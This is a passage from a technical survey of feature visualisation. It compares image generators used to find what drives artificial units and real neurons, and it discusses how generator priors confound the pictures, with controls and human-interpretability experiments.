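Real neurons add another difficulty, because the same image produces a different number of spikes each time. Xiao and Kreiman imitated this by drawing each response at random around the unit's true activation, scaled so that a good image produced about 20 spikes, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The genetic algorithm still beat 10,000 random photographs in four of the five layers tested, but it beat the best photograph in ImageNet in only two.

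Noise also changed which algorithm was best. Xiao and Kreiman tried two alternatives to the genetic algorithm that estimate a gradient from the scores of slightly altered codes. Both did better than the genetic algorithm in the later layers without noise, but neither did once noise was added, probably because random variation in spike counts hides the small score differences these methods rely on.

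In these tests, Xiao and Kreiman used generators from a single family, and the choice among them had surprisingly little effect on activations. Generators trained to invert different layers of CaffeNet reached similar activations, and one trained on photographs of places did about as well as one trained on ImageNet. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that fc6 codes give the most readable pictures, because Xiao and Kreiman didn't compare readability.

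### Two generators for the same neuron

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, compared DeePSim, the fc6 generator from the earlier experiments, with BigGAN, which nearly always draws a recognisable object. BigGAN's images are much closer to ImageNet photographs, with an FID of 10 against 197 for DeePSim, but DeePSim is much better at reconstructing an arbitrary photograph. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, another closed-loop study that used the fc6 generator, attributes DeePSim's range of images to codes unlike any seen in training, which can produce shapes and textures that belong to no particular object.

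Wang and Ponce ran both searches at the same time on the same site in the monkey's brain and mixed their images together, so that changes in the recording or in the monkey's attention would affect both equally. They used CMA-ES, an algorithm that repeatedly draws codes from a Gaussian distribution, moves its centre towards the best codes, and adjusts its shape. They analysed 154 paired searches in two monkeys. They counted a search as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above that of the first two generations.

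| Brain area | Successful with DeePSim | Successful with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (early) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 (intermediate) | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT (late) | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

BigGAN's first images produced stronger responses than DeePSim's, so its responses had less room to increase. This higher starting point cannot explain the results in V1 and V4, where DeePSim's final images also produced the stronger responses. In posterior IT, the two generators' final images produced about equally strong responses, and when both searches succeeded, BigGAN's took fewer generations.

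In artificial units, by contrast, DeePSim reached higher activations than BigGAN in every layer tested, including the layer that outputs object classes. It also did so when Wang and Ponce used gradient ascent, so the evolutionary algorithm was not responsible. They take the contrast with neurons as a sign that current vision networks do not fully capture how posterior IT works. Even thorough tests on artificial units can therefore be a poor guide to which generator will work well for a neuron.

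The two generators can produce very different images for the same neuron. At one site in posterior IT, BigGAN's search ended with a bird-like creature on grass and DeePSim's with a brown curved surface, yet the firing rates were statistically indistinguishable. Wang and Ponce suggest that the neuron was responding to a curved edge, which the bird's neck also contains. Someone who saw only the BigGAN image might conclude that the neuron responds to birds.

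Wang and Ponce looked for such shared parts across all the sites by mapping which regions of the images best predicted the firing rate. Maps for the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 when they came from the same site and close to zero when they came from different sites. The difference is statistically clear, but 0.13 is low, so the shared-part explanation fits some sites much better than others. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things could also produce two different pictures, and they do not rule this out.

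### Guiding a diffusion model with a predicted response

Ponce and colleagues also ran their loop on the average response of up to 32 recording sites, and the images again improved. They suggested that the method could work with coarser measurements, including functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). An fMRI scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. It is safe for people, but each response takes several seconds to unfold, so searching over 10,000 images is very slow.

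Luo and colleagues avoided the loop by training an encoding model, a network that predicts a brain's response to an image. Their method, BrainDiVE, uses recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which volunteers looked at thousands of everyday photographs in the scanner. For each volunteer, about 9,000 photographs served for training and about 1,000 for testing. The model passes an image $x$ through CLIP's image encoder $E$, scales the result to length 1, and applies one linear layer:

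$$\hat r(x) = W\,\frac{E(x)}{\|E(x)\|} + b .$$

Each row of $W$ corresponds to one voxel, and training fits only $W$ and $b$. Averaging $\hat r$ over the voxels in a brain region gives a single number, whose gradient can guide a diffusion model just as the gradient for any other unit can. BrainDiVE gives Stable Diffusion an empty prompt, so the image content comes from the guidance and from what the diffusion model tends to generate.

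The encoding model receives a blend of the noisy latent $x_t$ and the predicted clean latent $\hat x_0$:

$$x'_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat x_0 + \big(1-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,x_t .$$

Early in sampling, when $x_t$ is mostly noise, nearly all the weight is on the prediction. Near the end, most of the weight moves to $x_t$, which is almost clean by then.

Luo and colleagues tested BrainDiVE on brain regions known to respond to faces, places, bodies, words or food. A CLIP-type classifier sorted images into these five categories. The table shows how often it chose the category that the region is known to respond to, averaged over the regions.

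| Images | Volunteer 1 | Volunteer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Top 1% of photographs, by measured response | 53.0% | 63.6% |
| Top 10% of generated images, by predicted response | 77.0% | 78.8% |

The generated images clearly show the expected categories, but the comparison favours them in several ways. Everyday photographs contain many things, so one with a face in it may be counted as food. Measured responses are noisy, so some photographs in the top 1% will be there by chance. The classifier and the encoder that guided the images were also trained on the same huge collection of captioned pictures, so they may have learned similar representations of a typical face or meal. None of the percentages measures a brain's response to a generated image.

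BrainDiVE is more informative when two regions are hard to tell apart. The fusiform face area (FFA) and the occipital face area (OFA) both respond to faces. Luo and colleagues asked people which region's images contained more abstract shapes or lines. For the first volunteer's top photographs, 24% of answers favoured the OFA and 21% the FFA. For the generated images, 80% favoured the OFA and 6% the FFA. This fits earlier research suggesting that the OFA responds more to simple parts of faces. But optimisation would magnify a small error in the encoding model as well as a small real difference. Researchers would have to show the generated images to the same volunteers in a scanner to tell which it had magnified.

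The same approach works with recordings from animals. *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (2023) uses gradients from a model of macaque area V4. According to Luo and colleagues, it produces greyscale images.

### Vis-Lens: arranging images by activation

Guidance repeats the search for every picture, whereas Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, train a model once for each brain region and then make pictures by moving a point in the model's latent space. Their method, Vis-Lens, starts from a photograph's CLIP embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers. A variational autoencoder, which learns to compress or re-encode data into a latent space with a chosen shape, turns the embedding into a latent $z$ and back.

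An ordinary variational autoencoder pulls all its latents towards one centre. Vis-Lens uses two centres, $\mu_{\text{pos}}$ for images that raise the region's response above its average and $\mu_{\text{neg}}$ for images that lower it. For an image with response $r$, measured in standard deviations from the average, the distribution around the relevant centre has a width of about $\lambda/|r|$, where $\lambda$ is a constant. The penalty for distance from the centre is proportional to the inverse square of this width, so at the same distance it is 16 times larger for a response of 2 than for a response of 0.5. The latents of images that barely affect the region can lie almost anywhere.

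To change a photograph, Vis-Lens moves its latent part of the way to one of the centres,

$$z' = \alpha\,\mu + (1-\alpha)\,z ,$$

converts $z'$ back to a CLIP embedding, and passes this to Stable Diffusion. No gradient is needed at this stage. If $\alpha$ is 1, however, nothing of the original photograph remains in $z'$, and every photograph leads to the same embedding.

Zhao and colleagues compared Vis-Lens with BrainACTIV, a 2025 method that fits a straight line to the responses in CLIP's embedding space. BrainACTIV moves an embedding forwards along that line to raise the response and backwards to lower it. The table gives the predicted change in response, where more positive is better for raising and more negative is better for lowering.

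| Region | Raising: Vis-Lens / BrainACTIV | Lowering: Vis-Lens / BrainACTIV |
|---|---|---|
| TE2p | 0.242 / 0.207 | −0.136 / 0.149 |
| IP0 | 0.498 / 0.463 | −0.699 / 0.186 |
| IP1 | 0.153 / 0.044 | −0.073 / 0.092 |
| OFA (faces) | 1.052 / 1.155 | −0.660 / 0.213 |
| FFA (faces) | 0.891 / 0.976 | −0.580 / −0.484 |
| EBA (bodies) | 0.963 / 1.160 | −0.810 / −0.669 |
| OPA (places) | 0.699 / 0.699 | −0.824 / −0.172 |

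Vis-Lens lowers the response more than BrainACTIV in all seven regions, and in four of them BrainACTIV raises it instead. The results are mixed for raising the response, which is what feature visualisation usually needs. Vis-Lens does better in the three less-studied regions at the top of the table, ties in the OPA, and does worse by roughly 10% in both face areas and 17% in the body area. Similarly, in eight further visual areas from V1 to V4t, Vis-Lens lowers the response more in all eight but raises it more in only three.

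Vis-Lens probably lowers responses better than BrainACTIV because it has a separate centre for low responses. BrainACTIV is based on the assumption that what suppresses a region is the opposite of what excites it, which need not be true. Vis-Lens also has a better FID in all seven regions (137 to 178, compared with 189 to 256). Zhao and colleagues pooled the images for raising and lowering responses before computing FID, so the scores do not show whether the images meant to excite a region are more realistic on their own.

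Vis-Lens was also tested on units in two artificial networks. The ten photographs that most activated one unit showed green plants and insects. Vis-Lens produced images that matched this theme and activated the unit more than BrainACTIV's did. Its images also activated a unit in a vision transformer more than BrainACTIV's did, but they did not make clear what that unit responds to. This test is more direct because the activations come from the unit itself rather than a model of it, but it includes only a few examples.

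### What a recording adds to a prediction

All the brain responses in the Vis-Lens table are predictions, and Zhao and colleagues describe their study as entirely simulated. Vis-Lens and BrainACTIV use the image encoder CLIP to make the images, but the predictor uses a different one, DINO, so an image that merely exploits a quirk of CLIP should not score well. Zhao and colleagues also checked the results with a predictor trained on another volunteer's responses. The predicted rise in the FFA was then 0.98 instead of 0.85, while the predicted fall in a region that responds to words shrank from 0.28 to 0.09. But all these predictors learned from responses to ordinary photographs, and they may be wrong in the same way about images unlike those photographs.

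Activation maximisation makes this problem worse than it would be for a random set of new images, because it searches for the highest predictions, and these include images whose effect the model overestimates. Recordings from monkeys suggest one way this could happen. After a BigGAN search, Wang and Ponce varied the final code along many directions and recorded the response at each step. When the search had raised the firing rate substantially, 52% of the directions that affected the neuron gave a bell-shaped curve, which falls on both sides of a peak, and 12% gave a steady slope. After weaker searches, 25% were bell-shaped and 36% were slopes. A model fitted only to images on the slope could predict that the response keeps rising, and a search using that model would continue past the peak.

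Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used an artificial network to design images for area V4, showed them to macaques, and produced the patterns of activity they had aimed for. Ponce and colleagues, however, report that their evolved images drove IT neurons more strongly than images optimised on network models of those neurons. Xiao and Kreiman see a case for combining the approaches, since a model allows unlimited trials and searching directly with neurons does not depend on the model being right. One could design candidate images with the model, then use the limited recording time to improve the best ones.

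A neuron's recorded response to an image is evidence, which doesn't depend on the accuracy of a model, that the whole image made the neuron fire at that rate. But if the image was shown only once, the response may have been high by chance, because the search selects lucky responses as well as the best images. Ponce and colleagues tested for this in their monkey-selective neuron by showing its evolved images again two days later, ten to twelve times each. Images from later generations still produced larger responses than those from earlier ones.

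A strong response also doesn't mean that everything in the image contributed to it. Some of the evolved images contained an odd patch just right of the centre, which Ponce and colleagues traced to a fault in the generator. The patch was easy to recognise because it appeared in the same place for different neurons and in searches on artificial units. A plausible background that the generator added to only one neuron's images would be much harder to spot, and the only way to find out whether it affects the response is to change it and record again.

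## Does the picture show the unit or the generator?

A generator can add things to a picture that have no effect on the unit, and it can fail to draw things that the unit responds to strongly. The additions will often look right to the person studying the unit, because generators and people tend to agree on what looks natural. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) found that the prediction errors of 25 image and video generators tracked people's judgements of how natural an image looks, with correlations of up to 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for physical scenes.

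### The grass under the lawn mower

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) treated grass in a generated lawn-mower picture as some evidence that the unit responds to grass, and the mowers they generated had grass under them. But the generator was trained on photographs, in which lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so it may add grass whether or not the grass raises the unit's activation. Both explanations could be true, because the classifier was trained on the same ImageNet photographs.

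The tilted distribution, which reweights natural images by $e^{\beta s(x)}$, shows how little the grass proves. Split an image into an object $a$ and its surroundings $b$, and suppose that the activation depends only on the object. Then

$$q_\beta(a,b) \;\propto\; p(a)\,p(b\mid a)\,e^{\beta s(a)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q_\beta(b\mid a) = p(b\mid a).$$

Even a perfect sampler would put grass under mowers exactly as often as the prior does.

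Suppose 80% of the mowers in the prior stand on grass (the numbers here are invented). If the unit ignores grass, about 80% of the mowers in the samples will too. If grass adds 1 to the activation and $\beta = 2$, the odds of grass rise from 4 to 1 to about 30 to 1, so about 97% of the sampled mowers will stand on grass. A single picture with grass is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to grass, because such a picture is only 1.2 times as likely as it would be if the unit ignored grass. A picture without grass is more informative, because it is about six times as likely if the unit ignores grass as if it responds to grass.

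Searching for the single best picture makes the problem worse. If the unit ignores the surroundings, the best picture has whichever surroundings are most probable under the prior, so every picture of a mower could show it on a lawn. DGN-AM, the code search that produced the 2016 pictures, searches this way, although its prior over codes is crude.

### Evidence that the unit shapes the picture

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their pictures showed what the units responded to or what the generator tended to produce. They trained three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. They made the altered photographs for the first network by cutting each original into quarters and reassembling them in random order. For the second, they swapped the colour channels, and for the third, they blurred the photographs.

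They then used the same generator as before to make pictures for both halves. The pictures for ordinary classes often showed coherent objects with realistic colours and sharp details. Those for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out details, depending on the network. Each network had both kinds of unit, so a general difference between networks can't explain the result. The generator had learned to rebuild ordinary photographs, yet it produced pictures unlike them for the altered classes.

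This is good evidence that a unit can override the generator when the two favor different images. But they may not conflict over the grass, because a unit that ignores grass provides no gradient to remove it. A more direct test would be to train a classifier on lawn mowers pasted onto random backgrounds, so that grass no longer helped identify them. If the generated pictures still showed lawns, the generator would be the likely source.

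A second experiment looked at the object's pose. The pictures for some class outputs were canonical, meaning that they showed the whole object in a standard view, such as a single centred table lamp. Others showed patches of dog fur or a school bus off to one side. Nguyen and colleagues counted how many training photographs in ten classes were canonical.

| Classes without canonical pictures | Canonical photographs | Classes often with canonical pictures | Canonical photographs |
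|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

They split each of the five classes on the left into two, one with the canonical photographs and one with the rest, and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. The pictures for the canonical units now showed a whole school bus with wheels and windows, an Irish terrier on its feet, and a tabby standing and facing forwards. The pictures for the other units were much the same as before.

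The generator could evidently draw a whole bus, so the earlier pictures lacked one because of what the unit had learned. The percentages alone are less convincing, since cup and joystick have almost the same share but fall on opposite sides of the table. The canonical classes also had few original photographs. If 2% of a class of about 1,300 photographs are canonical, that leaves only about 26 buses, which Nguyen and colleagues expanded to the usual class size by making altered copies. A unit trained on so few originals may respond to a much narrower range of images than an ordinary class output does.

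They also followed a network through training, making new pictures every 10,000 steps with the same generator. The pictures for "swimming trunks" at first showed people against a blue ocean, but gradually changed to show the clothing itself by around 300,000 steps. This is closer to the grass question, because the surroundings changed while the generator did not, though it is only one unit and the researchers judged the change by eye. Similarly, the diffusion model did not always include a court when Zhou and colleagues' tennis-ball feature was highly active.

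In both the altered-image and canonical-class experiments, the generator could draw what the units had learned. Neither experiment tested a unit that responds to something the generator can't draw, such as a faint pattern of static. The experiments also don't show how other generators would behave. BigGAN, for example, nearly always draws a recognisable object, so it might have been less likely to draw images like the cut-up photographs.

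### Evidence that the generator shapes the picture

DGN-AM's pictures were best for CaffeNet, the network its generator had learned to invert. Nguyen and colleagues also used DGN-AM on two other ImageNet classifiers, the 22-layer GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet. The pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for the ResNet, whose architecture differs more from CaffeNet's.

The classifiers that gave worse pictures had not necessarily learned less. The ResNet's pictures were worse than GoogLeNet's, but its top five guesses included the correct label 93.3% of the time, compared with 88.9% for GoogLeNet. Within CaffeNet's architecture, picture quality tended to follow accuracy. Versions trained on 10% and 25% of ImageNet, with accuracies of 20.2% and 31.5% on new photographs, gave recognisable but worse pictures than the fully trained network, which reached 57.4%.

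Changing the target network's training data affected the results less than changing its architecture. The generator worked well on an AlexNet trained to recognise places, even though the generator had learned from ImageNet's mostly object-centred photographs. It did less well on a heavily modified CaffeNet that recognised human activities in video frames, but that network differed in both its training images and its architecture.

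*Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) suggests one reason why this family of generators suits convolutional networks. The generators' codes come from a convolutional network's features, which resemble those of other convolutional networks, so a unit's activation may change in a simple way as the code changes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the ResNet pictures may also be poor because gradients travel less well through deep networks, but they did not separate the effect of depth from the effect of a mismatched generator. Either way, differences between two networks' pictures can come from the method.

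#### Adding a text score

The next test held the activation nearly constant while something else changed the picture. Zhou and colleagues guided EnergyDPS with a second score in addition to the activation. This score, $f(x)$, came from CLIP and measured how well the picture matched a text describing a great white shark swimming underwater. The target distribution became

$$q(x) \;\propto\; p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x) + \eta f(x)},$$

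where $\eta$ sets the strength of the text guidance. They published four pictures with these scores:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text score | 4.2 | 10.1 | 31.3 | 40.8 |
| Activation | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 16.1 |

The content of the pictures changed greatly from the first to the last, while the activation barely changed. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the text score with a reward for matching a reference image pixel by pixel, the pictures came to resemble the reference, again at about the same activation.

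They present these results as a warning against adding an outside goal when explaining a unit. The results also bear on the choice of generator, because the terms can be regrouped:

$$q(x) \;\propto\; \big[\,p(x)\,e^{\eta f(x)}\,\big]\; e^{\beta s(x)}.$$

The term in brackets is another prior, one that makes sharks more likely, so adding the text score is equivalent to using a different generator and guiding it with the unit as usual. If two priors can give such different pictures at the same activation, the activation leaves much of the content undetermined. In an ordinary run, the generator's prior determines the rest.

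The test is small, and it doesn't show where in each picture the feature was active. All four pictures might contain the same small trigger in different surroundings, in which case the feature's contribution would have stayed the same, but a reader would have trouble telling it apart from the rest of the picture.

#### Swapping the diffusion model

When Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with the one trained only on faces, picture quality fell, but the faces-only model still scored higher on QualiCLIP than MACO and DiffExplainer on the same 100 features. Some of the features in their experiments seem to respond to candles, mesh textures or tennis balls, which a model of faces is unlikely to draw well. The faces-only model's score is therefore a good reason not to treat picture quality as a measure of faithfulness.

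Zhou and colleagues report no activations for these pictures, which would have been more informative. If the faces-only model could not activate a candle feature as strongly as the top photographs did, that would suggest it lacked something the feature needed. If it could, the pictures might have revealed an unexpected trigger.

They concede that even a broad natural-image prior can miss evidence that doesn't look natural. A reader couldn't tell from an EnergyDPS picture that such evidence was missing.

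### Comparing how the network processes pictures and photographs

A synthetic picture can strongly activate a unit by activating different units in earlier layers than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested for this in Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. They reasoned that a good synthetic picture of a cat should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

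They picked ten classes at random and made ten synthetic pictures for each. For every layer, they ranked the activations that each image produced and measured how well the rankings of two images agreed. They scaled the result so that 1 was the typical agreement between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the agreement between photographs of different classes. Against photographs of their own class, the synthetic pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and higher in the last third.

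An ordinary shift in the kind of photograph is not enough to explain this result. Geirhos and colleagues tested two other collections of photographs, one of which contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class within each collection agreed with one another much more than the synthetic pictures agreed with ImageNet photographs.

All of these synthetic pictures came from the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, which has no trained generator. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running the check on any new visualisation method, but Zhou and colleagues do not report it for EnergyDPS. Pictures from a GAN or diffusion model would probably score better, because their edges and textures are more like those of photographs.

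However, a good score would not show which parts of a picture the unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass but not to cows, in a network trained on photographs where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass their check, even though the unit doesn't respond to the cow. The check can detect unnatural processing, but it would miss a generator's most likely error, which is to add something natural.

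#### What the best picture leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what anyone can infer from the images that activate a unit most and least. Someone who knows only these two images and their activations can predict the activation for a third image by guessing halfway between the two, which is off by at most half the difference between them. For neural networks in general, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. The same holds for several simpler kinds of function, including those made of straight-line pieces. A better guarantee requires strong extra knowledge, for example that the activation can change only slowly as the image changes.

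A version of the lawn-mower case shows why. Let $m$ be the amount of mower in an image and $g$ the amount of grass, each between 0 and 1, and consider three units:

$$s_1 = m, \qquad s_2 = g, \qquad s_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}(m+g).$$

A mower on a full lawn gives all three units their highest activation, 1, and an image with neither a mower nor a lawn gives them all their lowest, 0. These two images therefore can't distinguish the units, but a mower on concrete can, because it gives them activations of 1, 0 and ½. The first unit would be equally active without the lawn, but a generator that usually draws mowers on grass would add a lawn anyway.

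The proofs concern the best of all possible images, and Geirhos and colleagues did not test them on generators. They note that the argument extends to other choices, including dataset examples, as long as those images don't narrow down the possible functions too much. The best picture a generator can produce has the same weakness. But the results describe the worst case, and they leave open how often trained networks come close to it. The activation for a mower on concrete would be enough to tell these three units apart.

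### Controls

#### The same noise without guidance

With a diffusion model, the simplest control is to generate each picture a second time without guidance, using the same starting noise and the same noise added at each step. Anything that appears in both pictures didn't require guidance from the unit. If the unguided picture already shows a lawn, a lawn in the guided picture is very weak evidence about what the unit responds to.

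If the lawn appears only with guidance, the unit may still not be responding to lawns. Guidance may have added the lawn directly, or it may have added a mower, which led the generator to add a lawn. To judge which is more likely, we need to know how often the generator draws grass with mowers when the unit plays no part. For a text-to-image model, we can estimate this by generating pictures from the prompt "a lawn mower" and counting how many include a lawn.

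Zhou and colleagues compared guided and unguided samples as sets. They also compared guided pictures with a single reference image using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, and the difference grew as the activation rose. These measurements show how large the change was. Pairing guided and unguided pictures made from the same noise would also show which objects the guidance had added.

#### A second generator

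If two generators give different pictures for one unit at similar activations, the features the pictures share are the best candidates for what the unit responds to. For one of Wang and Ponce's neurons, for example, BigGAN produced a bird and the DGN-AM generator produced a brown curved surface.

Agreement between two generators is harder to interpret. If both were trained on ImageNet, they may both draw grass around a lawn mower because they learned from the same photographs. A more useful second generator would be trained on photographs that usually lack the suspect element, such as catalogue pictures of mowers on a white background. Its images should also activate the unit about as strongly as the first generator's, since otherwise the comparison mixes a change in content with a weaker response.

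#### Removing one element

The most direct control is to remove the suspicious element and measure the activation again. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe using DGN-AM to make images for which a captioning network would output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images contained branches and trees but no birds.

The missing bird could have meant that the generator was bad at drawing birds. To test this, the researchers took a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network had captioned correctly, and removed the bird with Photoshop. The network still reported a bird. Because the photograph did not come from the generator, the result confirms that the branch alone could lead the network to report a bird. It also shows that the generator does not always draw together objects that usually appear together.

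For the lawn mower, it helps to remove each element separately and then both together. The activations below are invented for four units that respond equally to the original picture.

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mower on grass | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Mower on concrete | 12 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Grass without a mower | 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Concrete without a mower | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

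Unit A responds to the mower, and the generator supplied the lawn. Unit B responds to grass, so it would be wrong to call it a lawn-mower unit. Unit C responds to both. On plain concrete, the mower alone adds 6 to its activation, grass alone adds 5, and together they add 11. Unit D responds mainly to the combination. The mower and grass separately add only 2 and 1, but together they add 11. Inferring that the unit responds to grass would be correct only for units B, C and D.

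The edit itself can change the unit's activation. Concrete may suppress a unit that does not respond to grass, or the edge of the edited region may activate it. To check for this, one can also replace the grass with sand or snow, and make an edit of the same size somewhere that should not matter, such as the sky. If unit C's activation is 7 on concrete, 7.4 on sand and 6.8 on snow, but 11.9 when only the sky changes, the drop is very likely due to losing the grass.

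Editing the pixels directly is safer than asking the generator for "a lawn mower on concrete", because a new prompt can change the mower too. For class outputs, it helps to compare the raw activation as well as the probability, because a fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.95 looks small but reduces the odds from 999:1 to 19:1. Repeating the edits on real photographs would show whether the result depends on an exaggerated mower that the search produced.

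Removing elements from a picture can't reveal something the generator never drew, but comparing the picture's activation with that of the top photographs can help. If the photographs reach 14 and the generator's best picture reaches only 5, the generator is probably missing something, or the search has failed. A match is less informative, because the unit may respond even more strongly to something that isn't in the photographs and that the generator can't draw. An unconstrained pixel search could find such a trigger, but this kind of search finds unrecognisable images that strongly activate most class outputs, so finding one for this unit would reveal little about how it responds to photographs.

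## Do the images help people understand or debug a network?

A picture that shows what drives a unit should help a person predict how the unit will respond to a new image. This is easy to test, because running the network gives the correct answer. Three experiments published between 2020 and 2023 used this test to compare synthetic images with the photographs that activate a unit most. The synthetic images came from gradient ascent without a trained generator, so the results may not apply to images from GANs and diffusion models.

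### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people could predict the activations of channels in the Inception V1 classifier. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. These were either photographs or synthetic images made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's range of activations and one from the bottom. They picked the one they expected to activate the channel strongly, then learned whether they were right.

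Ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic reference images and in 92% with photographs. Without references, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The synthetic images therefore helped, but less than photographs did. When participants answered correctly, they were also less confident with synthetic images than with photographs and took about 3.7 seconds longer.

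In a second experiment, which repeated the comparison with 23 participants, accuracy was 72% with synthetic references and 91% with photographs, so the benefit of synthetic images is less certain than the advantage of photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference, accuracy fell to about 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. People with experience of such networks did no better than people without it. Using channels that Olah and colleagues had picked out as easy to interpret made no significant difference.

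The task may seem to favour photographs, since the two images that participants choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how networks respond to natural images. That is reasonable, but the test doesn't measure whether synthetic images reveal a trigger that photographs don't contain.

### Predicting what happens when part of an image is covered

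Synthetic images should have an advantage in showing which part of a photograph matters, because a search that starts from noise might add only what raises the activation.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on the same network in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more.

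The experiment involved 323 crowd workers, and the analysis used 50 for each type of reference image. The researchers tested synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. They also tested simple rules that need no reference images.

| How the choice was made | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without reference images | 60% |
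| People with synthetic images | 67% |
| People with photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: cover the area with less variation in colour | 63% |

All types of reference image helped slightly, and none was significantly better than the others. The synthetic images therefore did as well as photographs, but there was no sign that they gave people the special insight into causes that their supporters had expected. Lack of effort by the crowd workers is unlikely to explain these results, because two of the researchers did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher.

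The task probably understates what participants understood. A square of fixed size may cover only part of what drives a unit, and in some trials the two copies produced similar activations. Accuracy tended to be higher when the activations differed more. Participants did very well on a few units, but on most they were close to chance or just above it.

### Less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the task of choosing between two photographs to 767 units from nine networks. More than 1,900 crowd workers took part, with 30 for each unit. With photographs as references, they chose correctly about 80% of the time in every network. Synthetic images helped less in every network where the researchers compared the two. Synthetic images helped more for a network trained to withstand small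 pixel changes than for its ordinary counterpart, but still far less than photographs did.

The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks. They kept the same references but replaced the most extreme photographs among the answer options with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with synthetic images.

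Around 13,000 of ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs activate the unit more than an image at the 99th percentile does. Nine references from the top can therefore be a poor guide even to other photographs that activate the unit strongly. Geirhos and colleagues had proved that a unit's most and least activating images may not determine how it responds to other images, and this experiment suggests that the problem also arises in practice.

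The top photographs might show different things from the 99th-percentile photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. This makes such a difference less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the content of images can still change as the activation rises, as it did for Zhou and colleagues' tennis-ball feature.

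#### Would images from a generator do better?

Some participants in the 2020 experiments found the synthetic images exhausting to understand. Pictures from a GAN or diffusion model are easier to recognise, so people might well do better on the original task with them. But these pictures are only worth making if they help more than photographs, which already look natural. Realism is also not enough, because accuracy on the harder version of the task fell sharply even when the references were real photographs.

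A generator can produce pictures at several levels of activation, which would show what moderately activates a unit. It can also make pairs of pictures that differ in only a few respects, as DiG-IN does. The top nine photographs provide neither, and either could help people with the harder task. But a generator that usually draws mowers on lawns could lead people to choose a photograph of a lawn when the unit responds only to the mower.

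Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception V1 this way would require over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automatic measures of how interpretable a unit is. In their own first attempts, neither how localised a unit's activation was within an image nor how rarely the unit was active reliably predicted how well people did.

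### Rating pictures for clarity

An easier approach is to ask people whether the pictures make sense. Zhou and colleagues did this for EnergyDPS, using the same 100 DINOv3 features as in their image-quality tests. The raters were four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite. They saw four pictures at a time, all made for the same feature by the same method, but weren't told which method. They briefly described what the pictures had in common and rated how clear the shared concept was from 1 to 4.

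| Method | Human raters | GPT | Gemini | Disagreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 | 0.292 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 | 0.264 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 | 0.251 |

The last column shows how much the raters' descriptions differed in meaning, as measured with CLIP's text encoder. Descriptions from raters who gave higher clarity scores counted for more.

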